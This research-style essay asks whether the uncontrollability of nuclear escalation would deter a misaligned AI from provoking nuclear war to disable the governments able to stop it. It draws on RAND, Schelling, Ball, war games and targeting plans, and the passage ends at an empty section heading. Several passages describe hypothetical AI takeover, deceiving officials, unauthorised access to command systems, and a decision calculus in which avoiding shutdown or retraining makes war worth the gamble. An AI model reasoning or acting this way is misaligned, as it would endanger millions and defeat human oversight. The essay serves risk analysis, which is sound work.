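# Would the Unpredictability of Nuclear War Deter a Capable AI from Starting One?

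## The argument and the questions it rests on

People who worry that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe usually fear either that people will turn very powerful AI into a weapon or that people will lose control of it (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Nuclear war is a concern in both cases. In the second, the concern is a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend and would reject. Some writers fear that such a system, once capable enough, might bring about a war between nuclear-armed states to weaken the people able to stop it.

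One argument is that a capable AI would have no good reason to start a nuclear war. Nobody, however intelligent, can control how such a war escalates, what it destroys or how it affects the climate, so an AI that wanted to achieve something afterwards would avoid one and seek power in other ways. The argument is initially plausible, but it combines several claims, some much better supported than others.

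### Why a misaligned AI might seek power

Developers train an AI on examples and feedback rather than writing its goals directly, so what it ends up pursuing may differ from what they meant. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), an Associated Press explainer, illustrates the danger with a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An advanced AI is told to make as many paper clips as possible, and it eventually turns the whole Earth into paper clip factories. It does not hate people, but they stand in the way of more paper clips.

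The same reasoning applies to goals other than making paper clips. Suppose one AI aims to prove theorems, another to score highly on some internal measure, and a third to increase one company's profits. All three need electricity, computing power and money, and can achieve more with more of them. All three also fail if their developers switch them off or retrain them to pursue something else. So an AI with almost any long-range goal has a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, a pattern philosophers call instrumental convergence. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a panel of dozens of experts, draws on the same idea. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes its warning about AI systems that form subgoals leading them to seek "human disempowerment or elimination".

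This is only a tendency, and it holds for systems that plan well and care about what happens later. An AI that cared only about finishing its current task would gain little from power.

Taken far enough, the reasoning leads to takeover, in which an AI, or several acting together, gains lasting control that people cannot reverse. States are the main obstacle because they can cut the power to a data centre, seize its hardware or use force. A nuclear war between the strongest states would damage all of these abilities at once, which is why some people think a misaligned AI might see an advantage in one. But according to the Associated Press explainer, many AI researchers worry less about an AI that decides to end humanity than about people, groups or nations that use AI to wipe out their adversaries.

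### Arsenals and launch authority

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of those were in military stockpiles for potential use. About 4,012 were already on missiles or with aircraft, and 2,100 to 2,200 were on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. Russia and the United States hold about 83 per cent of the usable warheads. China has around 620 and is adding to them faster than any other state, while North Korea has perhaps 60.

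These figures are outsiders' estimates from *World nuclear forces*, a yearbook chapter by Kristensen and Korda (2026). The chapter notes that New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026, which ended the official declarations made under it. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* gives the yields of today's US warheads as 8 to 475 kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb's yield was about 16 kilotons.

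Nuclear launch procedures are meant to ensure that weapons always launch on a legitimate order and never without one. These demands conflict, a problem Peter Feaver named the "always/never" dilemma, according to War on the Rocks. The United States resolves it by giving the decision to the president alone, who can order a launch without consulting anyone. With a Russian missile about thirty minutes away, the president would have only a few moments to decide on a response. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces the president's sole authority to a 1948 National Security Council document and notes that the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024.

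Elsewhere it is less clear who can order a nuclear strike. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) describes the arrangements in every nuclear state except North Korea. In France the president alone can give the order. In Britain the prime minister gives it, though defence officials who think it wrongful can appeal to the monarch. Three Russian officials have access to the codes, under a system meant to stop any one of them acting alone. Pakistan's council works by consensus. India also has a council, but Euronews (2017) reports that the prime minister makes the final decision. In China the authority lies with the Central Military Commission or perhaps only its chair, who is also the country's president. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making* instead describes a single head of state in command practically everywhere. Outsiders cannot tell which account is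 right, but on either one a few people decide, so anyone trying to forecast a nuclear war would have to forecast what those people would do.

### The four premises

Set out in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Nobody can control the outcome of a nuclear war, and greater intelligence would not change that.
2. A misaligned AI needs a workable outcome, meaning a state of the world after the war in which it can still pursue its goal.
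3. Other routes to power are open to the AI, and they are less risky.
4. The AI chooses by weighing these options against each other.

It follows that a capable misaligned AI would not start a nuclear war. No paper appears to make the whole case, but various writers have made parts of it, generally while arguing about something else.

Premise 1 raises the question of how much of the uncertainty a much better planner could remove. Some uncertainty is reducible, meaning that more data or thought would clear it up, and some would remain for any planner. Matt Korda, one of the compilers of SIPRI's figures, says in the institute's announcement that outsiders can no longer assume leaders will get accurate data in a nuclear crisis or act rationally. That is a good reason for human analysts to be humble, but it does not show that a superhuman analyst would be equally uncertain. The nearest thing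 to the strong claim, that no planner could remove the uncertainty, is in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). It says the battlefield performance of rival military AIs would stay "unknowable by humans or machines" even if their abilities could be measured accurately. The article does not argue this point at any length, and the point concerns AI weapons in general more than nuclear war.

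Premise 2 depends on what must survive for the AI to keep running. Today's systems need power stations, chip factories and repair crews, so a war that ended industrial society would probably end them too. Researchers at RAND, a US think tank, made a similar point about an AI that used a pandemic. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their judgement that, once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

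Premise 3 depends on how risky the alternatives are and how risky it is to do nothing yet. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to RAND from a group called the Existential Risk Observatory, suggests that an AI might win people over through the media until they no longer resisted, or pay them to do what it needed. Both sound less harmful than a nuclear war, to people and to the AI. But an AI that takes a slow route runs some risk each year that its developers will discover, retrain, replace or shut it down before it finishes.

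Premise 4 is an assumption about how the AI makes decisions, and real systems may not fit it. In the usual model, an agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the option's outcomes to the agent, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a war would leave a workable outcome one time in ten, patience would succeed one time in two, and the AI values the two successes equally. War is then a much worse choice than patience. But if the developers are about to replace the AI, so that patience would succeed only one time in twenty, war becomes the better bet, though it is exactly as unpredictable as before. Unpredictability therefore deters the AI only through its effect on the odds and through the AI's attitude to risk.

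### RAND's study of extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon in May 2025, is the most systematic work on AI and nuclear war as a threat to the species. Michael Vermeer summarised it in plain language in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They examined whether an AI could use nuclear war, engineered disease or climate change to kill every human being, which is a stricter test than whether it could cause civilisation to collapse.

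The team concluded that some people would most likely survive a nuclear war even if the AI could somehow launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. Humans are too many and too spread out for the explosions to reach them all. Fires in the most fuel-dense places would still put up less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. The team also judged a single nuclear winter, the cooling and darkening that follows when soot from burning cities reaches the stratosphere, unlikely to cause extinction. Vermeer puts the minimum population that could eventually revive the species at a few thousand. The team found the other two dangers more serious. It could not rule out extinction by engineered disease, and it thought that mass production of extremely potent greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable.

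According to the Associated Press explainer, the report's researchers also concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons because of safeguards in command systems, but that this could change if states brought AI into the decision chain or if AI gained unauthorised access.

All of this concerns ability. Vermeer says his team set aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and "asked only whether it could succeed". The study lists four things an AI would need to cause extinction: the objective of doing so, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide from them, and the ability to keep going without human support. It does not estimate how likely an AI is to choose war, so it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that a misaligned AI would not do so.

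It also measures success by a standard that an AI seeking power would not use. The Existential Risk Observatory argues in its reply that those who take power by force seldom kill all their subjects. It cites the Netherlands in 1940, a country of 9 million that surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. The example is weaker than those numbers suggest, because the bombing came during an invasion by a large army, and an AI would need a substitute for that army. Still, a war far too small to threaten the species could be large enough to break the governments that might restrain an AI. The AI would still have to deal with the survivors in RAND's analysis, but they might also keep its machines running.

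### Would leaders hand over the decision?

One could dismiss the whole worry more quickly by arguing that no AI will ever be in a position to launch anything. The AI Frontiers article makes this case at length, on technical and legal grounds. An AI trusted with launch decisions would have to resist every enemy attempt to feed it false inputs, which has proved very hard, and nobody has data from nuclear wars to train it on. A US defence act for 2025 also calls for a human in the loop, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should make decisions about nuclear use. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) calls that agreement "modest in scope" but something to build on.

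The author puts most weight on politics. Elected leaders trust their own judgement, and voters would punish anyone who proposed to give nuclear decisions to a machine. Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share those decisions. The author also argues that armed forces see little need for AI here, because it helps them with fast-moving conventional targets, whereas nuclear plans mostly concern large targets picked in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

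This is a convincing description of today. Kristensen and Korda, while noting how secret the systems are, also assume that AI's main role is in support work such as maintenance and training, not in launch authority. The forecast for later is weaker, partly because the same article reports that hypersonic weapons that manoeuvre around sensors could cut the time for a decision from 15–30 minutes to under 10. That pressure might tempt a government to automate the decision.

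In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) calls keeping a human in the loop "necessary" but "insufficient". Nuclear states have not agreed on what it means or how to enforce it, and leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own. According to the AI Frontiers article, leaders would not follow a machine's advice blindly. That may be true of most leaders, but the claim has to hold for every leader in every crisis.

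RAND's researchers considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear use, and only one requires a government to give AI a role in the decision. In the other two, AI deceives officials or gains control without authorisation. How likely either is depends on safeguards and on whether a misaligned AI would have any interest in trying. Studying whether governments will delegate nuclear decisions to AI cannot tell us whether it would.

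Experiments with current models do not answer it either. The article cites a King's College London study in which language models playing out international crises resorted to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. Those models were deciding on behalf of simulated states, not weighing a real war against a goal of their own with their own survival at stake.

If leaders do keep the decision, that supports the first premise. An AI that had helped start a war would have no authority over it once the fighting began. Officials in several capitals, short of time and possibly misinformed, would decide how many weapons to fire and when to stop.

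## Estimating how far escalation could be controlled

Escalation is an increase in the weapons used, places struck or states involved in a conflict. Theory, real crises and war games can all help in judging whether leaders could stop it, but each has a large gap. Theory explains how the people running a war might lose control of it, but gives little idea how often that would happen. Crises have real leaders and real stakes, but the only nuclear attacks in history were on Japan, which had no nuclear weapons, so nobody has seen what two nuclear states do after one has struck the other. War games can go past that point, but the players know that nobody will die. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) accepts that no one knows whether a limited nuclear war would stay limited.

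### How a war might get out of control

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic explanation in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960). A threat to start a war that would destroy both sides is hard to believe, but he argued that a government could instead do something that made such a war more likely and leave the rest to chance. If a man in a rowing boat threatens to drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows, the companion will not believe him, but might row if the man starts rocking the boat.

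On this view the brink of war is a curved slope that gets steeper on the way down, rather than an edge where a leader can stand safely and decide whether to jump. Neither the leader nor anyone watching knows quite how likely a slip has become. Small risks also add up. Schelling considers a threat that exposes both sides to a 1 per cent chance of disaster each week the enemy refuses to comply, and warns that it makes sense only if the enemy can comply quickly. If the weeks are independent, the chance of disaster is about 4 per cent after a month and 41 per cent after a year.

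A slip is possible only if governments lack full control over their own decisions, and Schelling thought that even calm and orderly governments lack it. Leaders act on incomplete evidence and ambiguous warnings. Several people usually take part, and they disagree about what matters and what the enemy intends. The result can depend on who is in the room or whether the staff have finished a study. An officer with delegated authority may choose differently than the president would have.

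A good enough spy could find out what a government knows about its own strength or resolve and has reason to hide. But a president who has never had to choose whether to escalate does not know what he would do, so a spy could not find that out. This does not settle whether a very capable system could forecast his choice, but Schelling gives the best reason to think that some of the uncertainty is irreducible.

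One weakness of his theory is that it is unclear where chance comes in. If a leader always has to give the order, a rational leader can always decline. The Watson Institute's *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023) introduces an article by Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott that approaches this puzzle through psychology and emotion.

Desmond Ball, an Australian strategist, thought that the command and communications network would fail whatever state the leaders were in. His paper *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* came out in 1981, when the Reagan administration planned to spend $18 billion over five years on command and communications. The Christian Science Monitor's *Strategist calls limited nuclear war 'nonsense'* reported at the time that the aim was to let Washington fire one or a few warning shots, wait for what it presumed would be a limited reply, and then respond in proportion.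 Ball argued that the network was an uncoordinated patchwork of large, fixed and fragile parts, and that more spending would not fix this. Airborne command posts could operate for only about three days. Keeping a war limited would also require Soviet cooperation, and Soviet doctrine showed no interest in limiting one.

*Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (Lin, 1983), a reader's condensation of the paper for an online discussion list, gives more of the reasoning. For massive retaliation, a command system has to survive only long enough to pass on one order. A measured war requires two-way contact with commanders over a long period, up-to-date information about what each side has hit, and a way to talk to the enemy. At the time, the American terminals of the hotline to Moscow were in command centres that an attack on Washington would destroy. According to the condensation, 2 per cent of Soviet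 warheads would be enough to make a coordinated, measured response impossible. Leaders who knew this would also feel pressure to use their weapons before they lost contact with them.

The International Institute for Strategic Studies, which published Ball's paper, had already judged that leaders would probably lack the information needed for full control after 50 to 100 detonations, according to *Doubts about nuclear war abilities*, a 1980 newspaper report.

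Ball's argument is narrower than his title suggests. Lin, in condensing the paper, notes that it does not claim that one or a few explosions would bring down the whole system, or that American forces would fail to receive an order to retaliate. The Christian Science Monitor adds that the conclusion concerns exchanges between the two superpowers' strategic forces, not nuclear use within Europe. So a war that stopped after a handful of explosions would not contradict Ball's argument. His evidence is also over forty years old, and outsiders know little about what has replaced the systems he studied. Carter (1985) wrote in Scientific American that until a few years earlier, knowledgeable officials had rarely discussed the subject in public.

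In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), the political scientist Barry Posen described how control could fail before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Armies in an ordinary war attack radars, airfields, command posts and submarines, some of which also serve the enemy's nuclear forces. The enemy then sees a decline in its second strike, the nuclear retaliation it could carry out with whatever survived an attack, and cannot tell whether the damage is deliberate. It may scatter its weapons, give launch authority to officers in the field, or fire while it still can. This can happen even if neither side wants a nuclear war. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that other countries' increasingly vulnerable command systems are now a greater danger than the American system that concerned Ball.

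### The case for restraint

Herman Kahn, a strategist who had worked at RAND, thought that people could fight a nuclear war in stages and stop partway. His *On Escalation* (1965) describes a ladder of 44 rungs, more than half of them above the first use of a nuclear weapon. Some thresholds, such as the first nuclear explosion or the first attack on a superpower's own territory, are so clear that both sides recognise them without any agreement. Each rung is worse than the one below, so leaders always have a reason to stop where they are. Kahn thought they would keep bargaining even after nuclear use, because both sides would still have a great deal to lose.

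Later advocates of limited nuclear options added the practical argument that a president should not have to choose between doing nothing and destroying the enemy's society, and that a small strike would give the enemy a chance to stop. Some also want escalation dominance, which means being stronger at every level of conflict so that the enemy never gains by escalating. These ideas still influence US policy. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2026) quotes the 2026 US National Defense Strategy's promise to adapt the country's nuclear forces with attention to "escalation management".

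The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) replies that no American president who actually faced the prospect of nuclear war thought such dominance achievable or safe. Those presidents could have been wrong, but their view suggests that a real president would be slow to test the theory. Dominance may also leave the weaker side with little to lose. A government that expects defeat and overthrow might reasonably gamble on a nuclear strike to force a stalemate, even at poor odds.

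Kahn and Ball disagree less than they seem to. Kahn's escalation ladder works only if each side can see which rung the other is on, and Ball argues that after enough explosions they could not. Kahn may well be right that escalation could be controlled after one or two explosions, with both capitals intact and the hotline open, but he is probably wrong about a hundred. This is a problem for an AI that wants a war to cripple the governments in its way, because a war large enough to do that would probably also destroy the means of ending it.

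### The submarine and the false alarm

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American warships hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 near the naval quarantine line around Cuba dropped small explosives to make it surface. They did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2012) describes extreme temperatures and equipment breakdowns aboard the Soviet submarines in the area.

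B-59 surfaced among ships and aircraft, and one of the planes turned on powerful searchlights. In an account held by the National Security Archive, Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, recalled that the light hurt the men's eyes and that the commander, Valentin Savitsky, could not understand what was happening. According to the archive's fuller narrative, Savitsky panicked, called for an urgent dive and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. The signalling officer and his equipment were in the way on the narrow stairway, which slowed Savitsky's descent. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. The submarine signalled to the Americans to stop their provocations and slipped away the next day.

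Peace News compares the accounts of three other Soviet officers, who all place the order earlier, while the submarine was still underwater, and say that Savitsky then changed his mind and surfaced. The officers differ about how far Arkhipov persuaded him, and Arkhipov himself played down his part. Savitsky also needed the consent of the two other senior officers to fire, so it is too strong to say that one man saved the world. But neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev knew what was happening on B-59 or could have intervened. Nobody can say what would have followed if Savitsky had fired. A nuclear attack on warships at sea might have been the kind of event that Kahn thought leaders could contain.

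The other famous case is a false alarm. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, three weeks after Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, computers at an early-warning centre outside Moscow showed one American missile on its way, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he reported a malfunction. He later explained that a real first strike was unlikely to begin with five missiles, that he did not trust the new satellite system, and that ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

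Petrov had no authority to launch. Had he passed the warning up as genuine, other officers would also have looked for confirmation from the radars, and the Soviet leadership would still have had to decide whether to launch. The process could have stopped at several points, and it stopped with Petrov. But whether it stops may depend little on a government's plans. Another officer on the same shift might have reported exactly what the screen showed, as his instructions required.

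### Wars that stayed limited

Fighting between nuclear states has also stopped well short of nuclear use. In the spring of 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers occupied heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India found them in May and fought to retake the ground, losing more than 500 soldiers. It used its air force from late May but ordered the pilots not to cross the line, even though this made their attacks harder and more dangerous. Pakistan at first denied that its regular troops were involved. In early July its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington and agreed to withdraw.

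In 2025 India and Pakistan fought within wider limits. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May Indian forces struck sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir. Over the next three days the two countries exchanged drones, missiles and artillery fire. On 10 May India hit several Pakistani air bases, including one near the military headquarters at Rawalpindi, and Pakistan attacked Indian bases in return. The two countries agreed a ceasefire the same day. The United States claimed credit for it, while India said the two armies had settled it directly.

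Kargil and the fighting of May 2025 are the best evidence that nuclear states can show restraint once people are dying. In both conflicts, governments under heavy public pressure set limits and mostly kept to them. But India refused to cross the Line of Control in 1999 and struck bases inside Pakistan in 2025, so limits that hold in one crisis may not hold in the next. Both conflicts also ended quickly and with outside help, and neither side came near a defeat that might have made a nuclear gamble attractive. Most importantly, nobody used a nuclear weapon, so the two conflicts provide a good deal of evidence about the lower rungs of Kahn's ladder but hardly any about the upper ones.

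### What war games add

Proud Prophet, a war game the Pentagon ran in 1983, is the best-known attempt to explore the higher levels of escalation. War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article by Frank Jones of the US Army War College, reconstructs it. The idea came from Schelling, who had wanted a superpower crisis game under President Kennedy, but the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, opposed it. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, agreed to one. It began on 13 June, ran round the clock for 12 days and involved several hundred people from the armed forces, the CIA and the State Department. One team played the United States and NATO, using their actual doctrine and a modified but realistic version of the American nuclear war plan. The other played the Soviet Union, using Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. Schelling ran the umpires. Weinberger and General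 John Vessey, the country's senior officer, secretly made the final decisions through stand-ins, because Weinberger thought the players would behave differently if they knew the two men were involved.

The game opened with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, which NATO took four days to trace. Warsaw Pact armies then invaded West Germany. NATO held, and the Soviet side used chemical weapons against its air bases. When the front began to break, Weinberger ordered the use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet side did the same and the front stabilised, but both sides moved on to larger weapons that wrecked ports and bridges across Europe. Each side explained its actions over a hotline, but neither trusted the other. Both then used strategic weapons in counterforce strikes, meaning strikes on the enemy's weapons and command, which damaged cities anyway. By then Western Europe and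 Poland were in ruins and the war had reached Hawaii, Alaska and American allies in Asia. Weinberger then ordered a general nuclear response, as NATO doctrine required. About half a billion people died in the game.

The game illustrates Ball's argument very well, but it is only one game, and the evidence about it is thin. The Pentagon has released only a heavily redacted report, so Jones relies mainly on what participants said later. One of them, Phillip Karber, concluded that the Soviets would not accept a ceasefire after limited American strikes, although US planners had assumed they would. But Americans were playing the Soviets. The game can show that people who follow both sides' written plans end up in a general war, but not that Soviet leaders would have followed theirs. Even on the American side, Weinberger and Vessey dropped several ideas from the plans after the game, including the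 early use of nuclear weapons. Jones notes that games in 2004 and 2018 had similar outcomes.

In other games, players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, examined the records of 26 American political-military games from 1958 to 1972, many of them with senior officials as players, and sorted the reasons players gave for their reluctance. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, reports that fear of retaliation came up in twelve games, doubts that nuclear weapons would do the job better in nine, worries about reputation in eight, ethics in three and precedent in one. The designers of a game called DETEX tried to make small nuclear weapons look as attractive and as safe as possible, but the players still saw no good use for them.

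Ludvik admires the study but thinks about a quarter of its coding decisions are debatable. He also points out that its online appendix describes most of the scenarios in only a few words, one of them just as a "Poland crisis". If that crisis resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO stayed out, it is not surprising that the players did not use nuclear weapons. Their restraint is impressive only if they were seriously tempted to use them, and readers would have to check the original game records to find out whether they were.

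Pauly's games and Proud Prophet mostly concern different decisions, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Pauly's players were choosing whether to be the first to use nuclear weapons, while Proud Prophet is interesting for what happened after someone had. In one of Pauly's games, EPSILON 72, the players complained that nobody would assure them that a conflict would not escalate once they had used nuclear weapons, so they held back and the conflict stayed under control. Fear of escalation can strongly restrain leaders before the first nuclear explosion, but afterwards the escalation has already begun, and concern about who will fire next replaces the reasons for waiting.

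The results of these games also depend on who plays. Ludvik mentions that Stanford undergraduates were much less cautious than officials in similar games in the 1960s. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of RAND's political-military games in the 1950s, reports that many of the staff had fled from or lived through the Second World War and that few took nuclear theorising lightly. Even so, their thinking depended on whether they saw nuclear war as possible, probable or almost inevitable. Language models in simulated crises are even less like the leaders who would make the real decisions than the students or RAND staff were.

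War games can still be accurate. During the Cuban crisis John McNaughton, a Pentagon aide who had played in Schelling's games, remarked on how realistic they now seemed. According to War on the Rocks, the Sigma games of 1962 to 1967 indicated that bombing alone would not win the war in Vietnam, but officials tried it anyway. Most of these games ran a scenario only once, which is not enough to estimate a probability. Newer games try to fix this by repetition. Schneider's *International Crisis Stability War Game* lists 580 players in 115 teams, who faced the same hypothetical crisis with different weaknesses in their nuclear command systems. That is enough teams for statistical analysis. However, each team made only two moves, with no opposing team and no umpire to decide the results, so the game cannot reproduce a spiral in which each side reacts to the other.

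### Multiplying the decisions

One way to estimate whether escalation could be controlled is to treat a crisis as a chain of decisions and calculate the chance that leaders hold back at every one. Suppose there are six decisions, roughly the number of steps in Proud Prophet's escalation after the attack on Bonn, and a 90 per cent chance of restraint at each. If the decisions are independent, the chance that leaders hold back at all six is 0.9^6, or about 53 per cent. If the chance at each decision is 95 per cent, the total rises to about 74 per cent. Leaders who are very likely to show restraint at any one decision may therefore still fail to do so over a whole crisis, and small differences in the estimate for each decision produce large differences in the overall estimate.

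The inputs are guesses, and some official guesses have been much worse than 90 per cent. W. J. Hennigan of the New York Times reports that in autumn 2022 a US intelligence assessment put the odds of a Russian nuclear strike at 50-50 if Ukrainian forces broke through the defences of Crimea. They did not break through, so the estimate was never tested.

The less obvious problem is the assumption that the six decisions are independent. The same people make all of them, with the same fears and the same faulty information, so the decisions tend to go well or badly together. Suppose half of all crises are calm, with a 99 per cent chance of restraint at every step, and half are tense, with an 81 per cent chance. The average chance at each step is still 90 per cent, but the chance that restraint holds at all six is 61 per cent, compared with 53 per cent if the decisions were independent. An assessor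 who uses the average would misjudge both kinds of crisis, because the chance is 94 per cent in the calm ones and 28 per cent in the tense ones.

Each decision also affects the next. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, studied whether two rational players could be driven to war because each fears what the other fears, so that a small initial chance of attack grows through a "multiplier". If a similar effect lowers the chance of restraint from 90 per cent at the first decision by five points at each later one, the chance that all six hold is 21 per cent. But leaders who get through one frightening night may become more careful. If the chance of restraint instead rises from 90 to 99 per cent over the six decisions, the chance that all six hold is about 72 per cent. Keeping restraint fixed at 90 per cent gives 53 per cent, and reasonable changes to that assumption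 give anything from about 20 to 70 per cent.

Suppose leaders face six decisions about whether to escalate, with a 90 per cent chance of restraint at each. One failure would move the conflict up a step, where it might stop. A general war like the one in the Proud Prophet war game would require repeated failures. If the decisions were independent, the chance of six failures in a row would be one in a million. That figure is too low to be credible, because it assumes restraint is as easy at the sixth decision, with Europe in ruins, as at the first. An assessor therefore needs at least two estimates, one of how likely leaders are to hold back before nuclear use and one of how likely they are to stop after it. There is much more evidence for the first, and most of it is encouraging. The second rests on theory and a few war games.

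### Eighty years without nuclear war

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that record is not enough to show why. People often argue from it instead of working through the considerations above. Some take it as proof that deterrence works and that leaders can control a crisis, while others point to the B-59 and Petrov incidents and say it was luck.

At least two states have had nuclear weapons since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and 77 years have passed without a nuclear war. If the risk had been 5 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would have been about 2 per cent, so a risk that high is hard to believe. The chance would have been 46 per cent at an annual risk of 1 per cent, and 93 per cent at 0.1 per cent. The record is therefore only about twice as likely at 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent, although the second risk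 is ten times greater. These figures also assume that every year was equally dangerous, but 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, was clearly more dangerous than most.

Near misses do not settle how far escalation could be controlled either, partly because outsiders hear of only some of them. The Soviet submarine commanders tried to suppress the story of B-59 for almost 40 years. That episode also involved both control and luck, since the requirement that other officers agree before a launch was a deliberate safeguard but the blocked stairway was an accident.

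An AI that considered starting a nuclear war would need to know whether governments could stop escalating after the first nuclear explosion, and at what level of destruction. Most of this record shows how they behave before that explosion. The 77 years of peace between nuclear powers provide almost no data on what would happen after it, for the AI or anyone else.

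## Estimating which targets would be struck

Even if an AI knew how far a nuclear war would escalate, it would still have to work out what the war would destroy. The size of the arsenals sets only an upper limit. The nuclear states have about 9,745 warheads available for use, but the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study ordered by the US Congress, describes four plausible wars that use 2,000, 400, 150 and one. The damage depends on the plans officers have prepared in peacetime, the option a leader picks, which weapons survive to be launched, how many of those work and get past defences, and how other nuclear states reply. Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues (1986), in *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*, thought it impossible to forecast the detailed conduct of a nuclear war, even though every nuclear state has elaborate plans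 for one.

Strategists distinguish counterforce strikes, which target the enemy's military, from countervalue strikes, which target its cities and industry. The two overlap. The National Academies count transport hubs as counterforce targets, but an enemy might strike a port either to stop an army or to cripple an economy.

### Plans made in peacetime

The first comprehensive American nuclear war plan was the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) describes it from declassified papers. The plan was essentially a single attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. A pre-emptive strike by the whole force would have sent more than 3,200 weapons at 1,060 targets, and retaliation by the forces on high alert would have sent 1,706 at 725 targets. President Eisenhower said the plan frightened the devil out of him. The head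 of the Marine Corps complained that it would attack every communist country on its list, even one that had stayed out of the war.

In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that the full attack would kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union, roughly half the population, and 104 million in China, according to Unredacted (2011), the blog of the National Security Archive. The writer Fred Kaplan, working from other official papers, put the total for the two countries at 285 million. The estimates differed by more than 70 million even though the plan was fixed and the attacker's own staff did the counting. Burr adds that the planners probably underestimated deaths because they concentrated on blast and neglected mass fires.

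President Kennedy's officials wanted more choices, but the next version of the plan gave them what one insider called "five choices for massive retaliation". A 1964 review kept the goal of 95 per cent damage to the most important nuclear targets and an option to destroy the Soviet Union as a "viable" society (National Security Archive, 2018). The plan's basic structure changed only in the late 1970s, after the Nixon and Carter administrations had pressed for limited options.

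The latest public guidance is the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024). It requires counterforce capabilities and does not rely on countervalue strikes. It instructs planners to seek to end any conflict with the least possible damage, and to threaten what adversaries value most, a phrase broad enough to cover a leader, an army or an industry. Military planners turn such guidance into plans in secret. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the guidance does not rule out a requirement to limit damage from several adversaries at once, which would affect how many warheads the United States needs to target enemy missile silos.

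These plans are changing again. According to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026), Pentagon officials said in August that a review would recommend more limited nuclear options. NBC News reported that the review would also give less weight to destroying enemy weapons before they could be launched in retaliation.

The move from one massive plan to many options has probably made the targets harder to predict. SIOP-62 gave the president few alternatives, so anyone who had read it in 1961 would have known most of what an American attack would hit. A reader of today's plans would still have to guess which option the president would choose. Outsiders also cannot read those plans. The National Security Archive says that more about the SIOP remains unknown than known, and that targets and weapon assignments have stayed secret for decades. The most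 detailed public target list comes from a 1956 American study, which Fox News describes as covering thousands of aim points in 1,200 cities.

Outsiders know even less about Russian and Chinese targeting. Russia's published doctrine, last revised in November 2024, describes the circumstances in which Russia might use nuclear weapons but does not list targets. China has promised never to use them first, which does not reveal what it would strike in retaliation. The Department of Defense says that China's lack of transparency raises questions about its strategy and doctrine. When China had only a few hundred warheads, analysts could reasonably suppose that it would aim at cities, since it could not hope to destroy the American arsenal. That inference weakens as China's arsenal grows. Western analysts therefore have to infer the other side's targets from its weapons, its geography and what they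 would do in its place.

### Who picks the option

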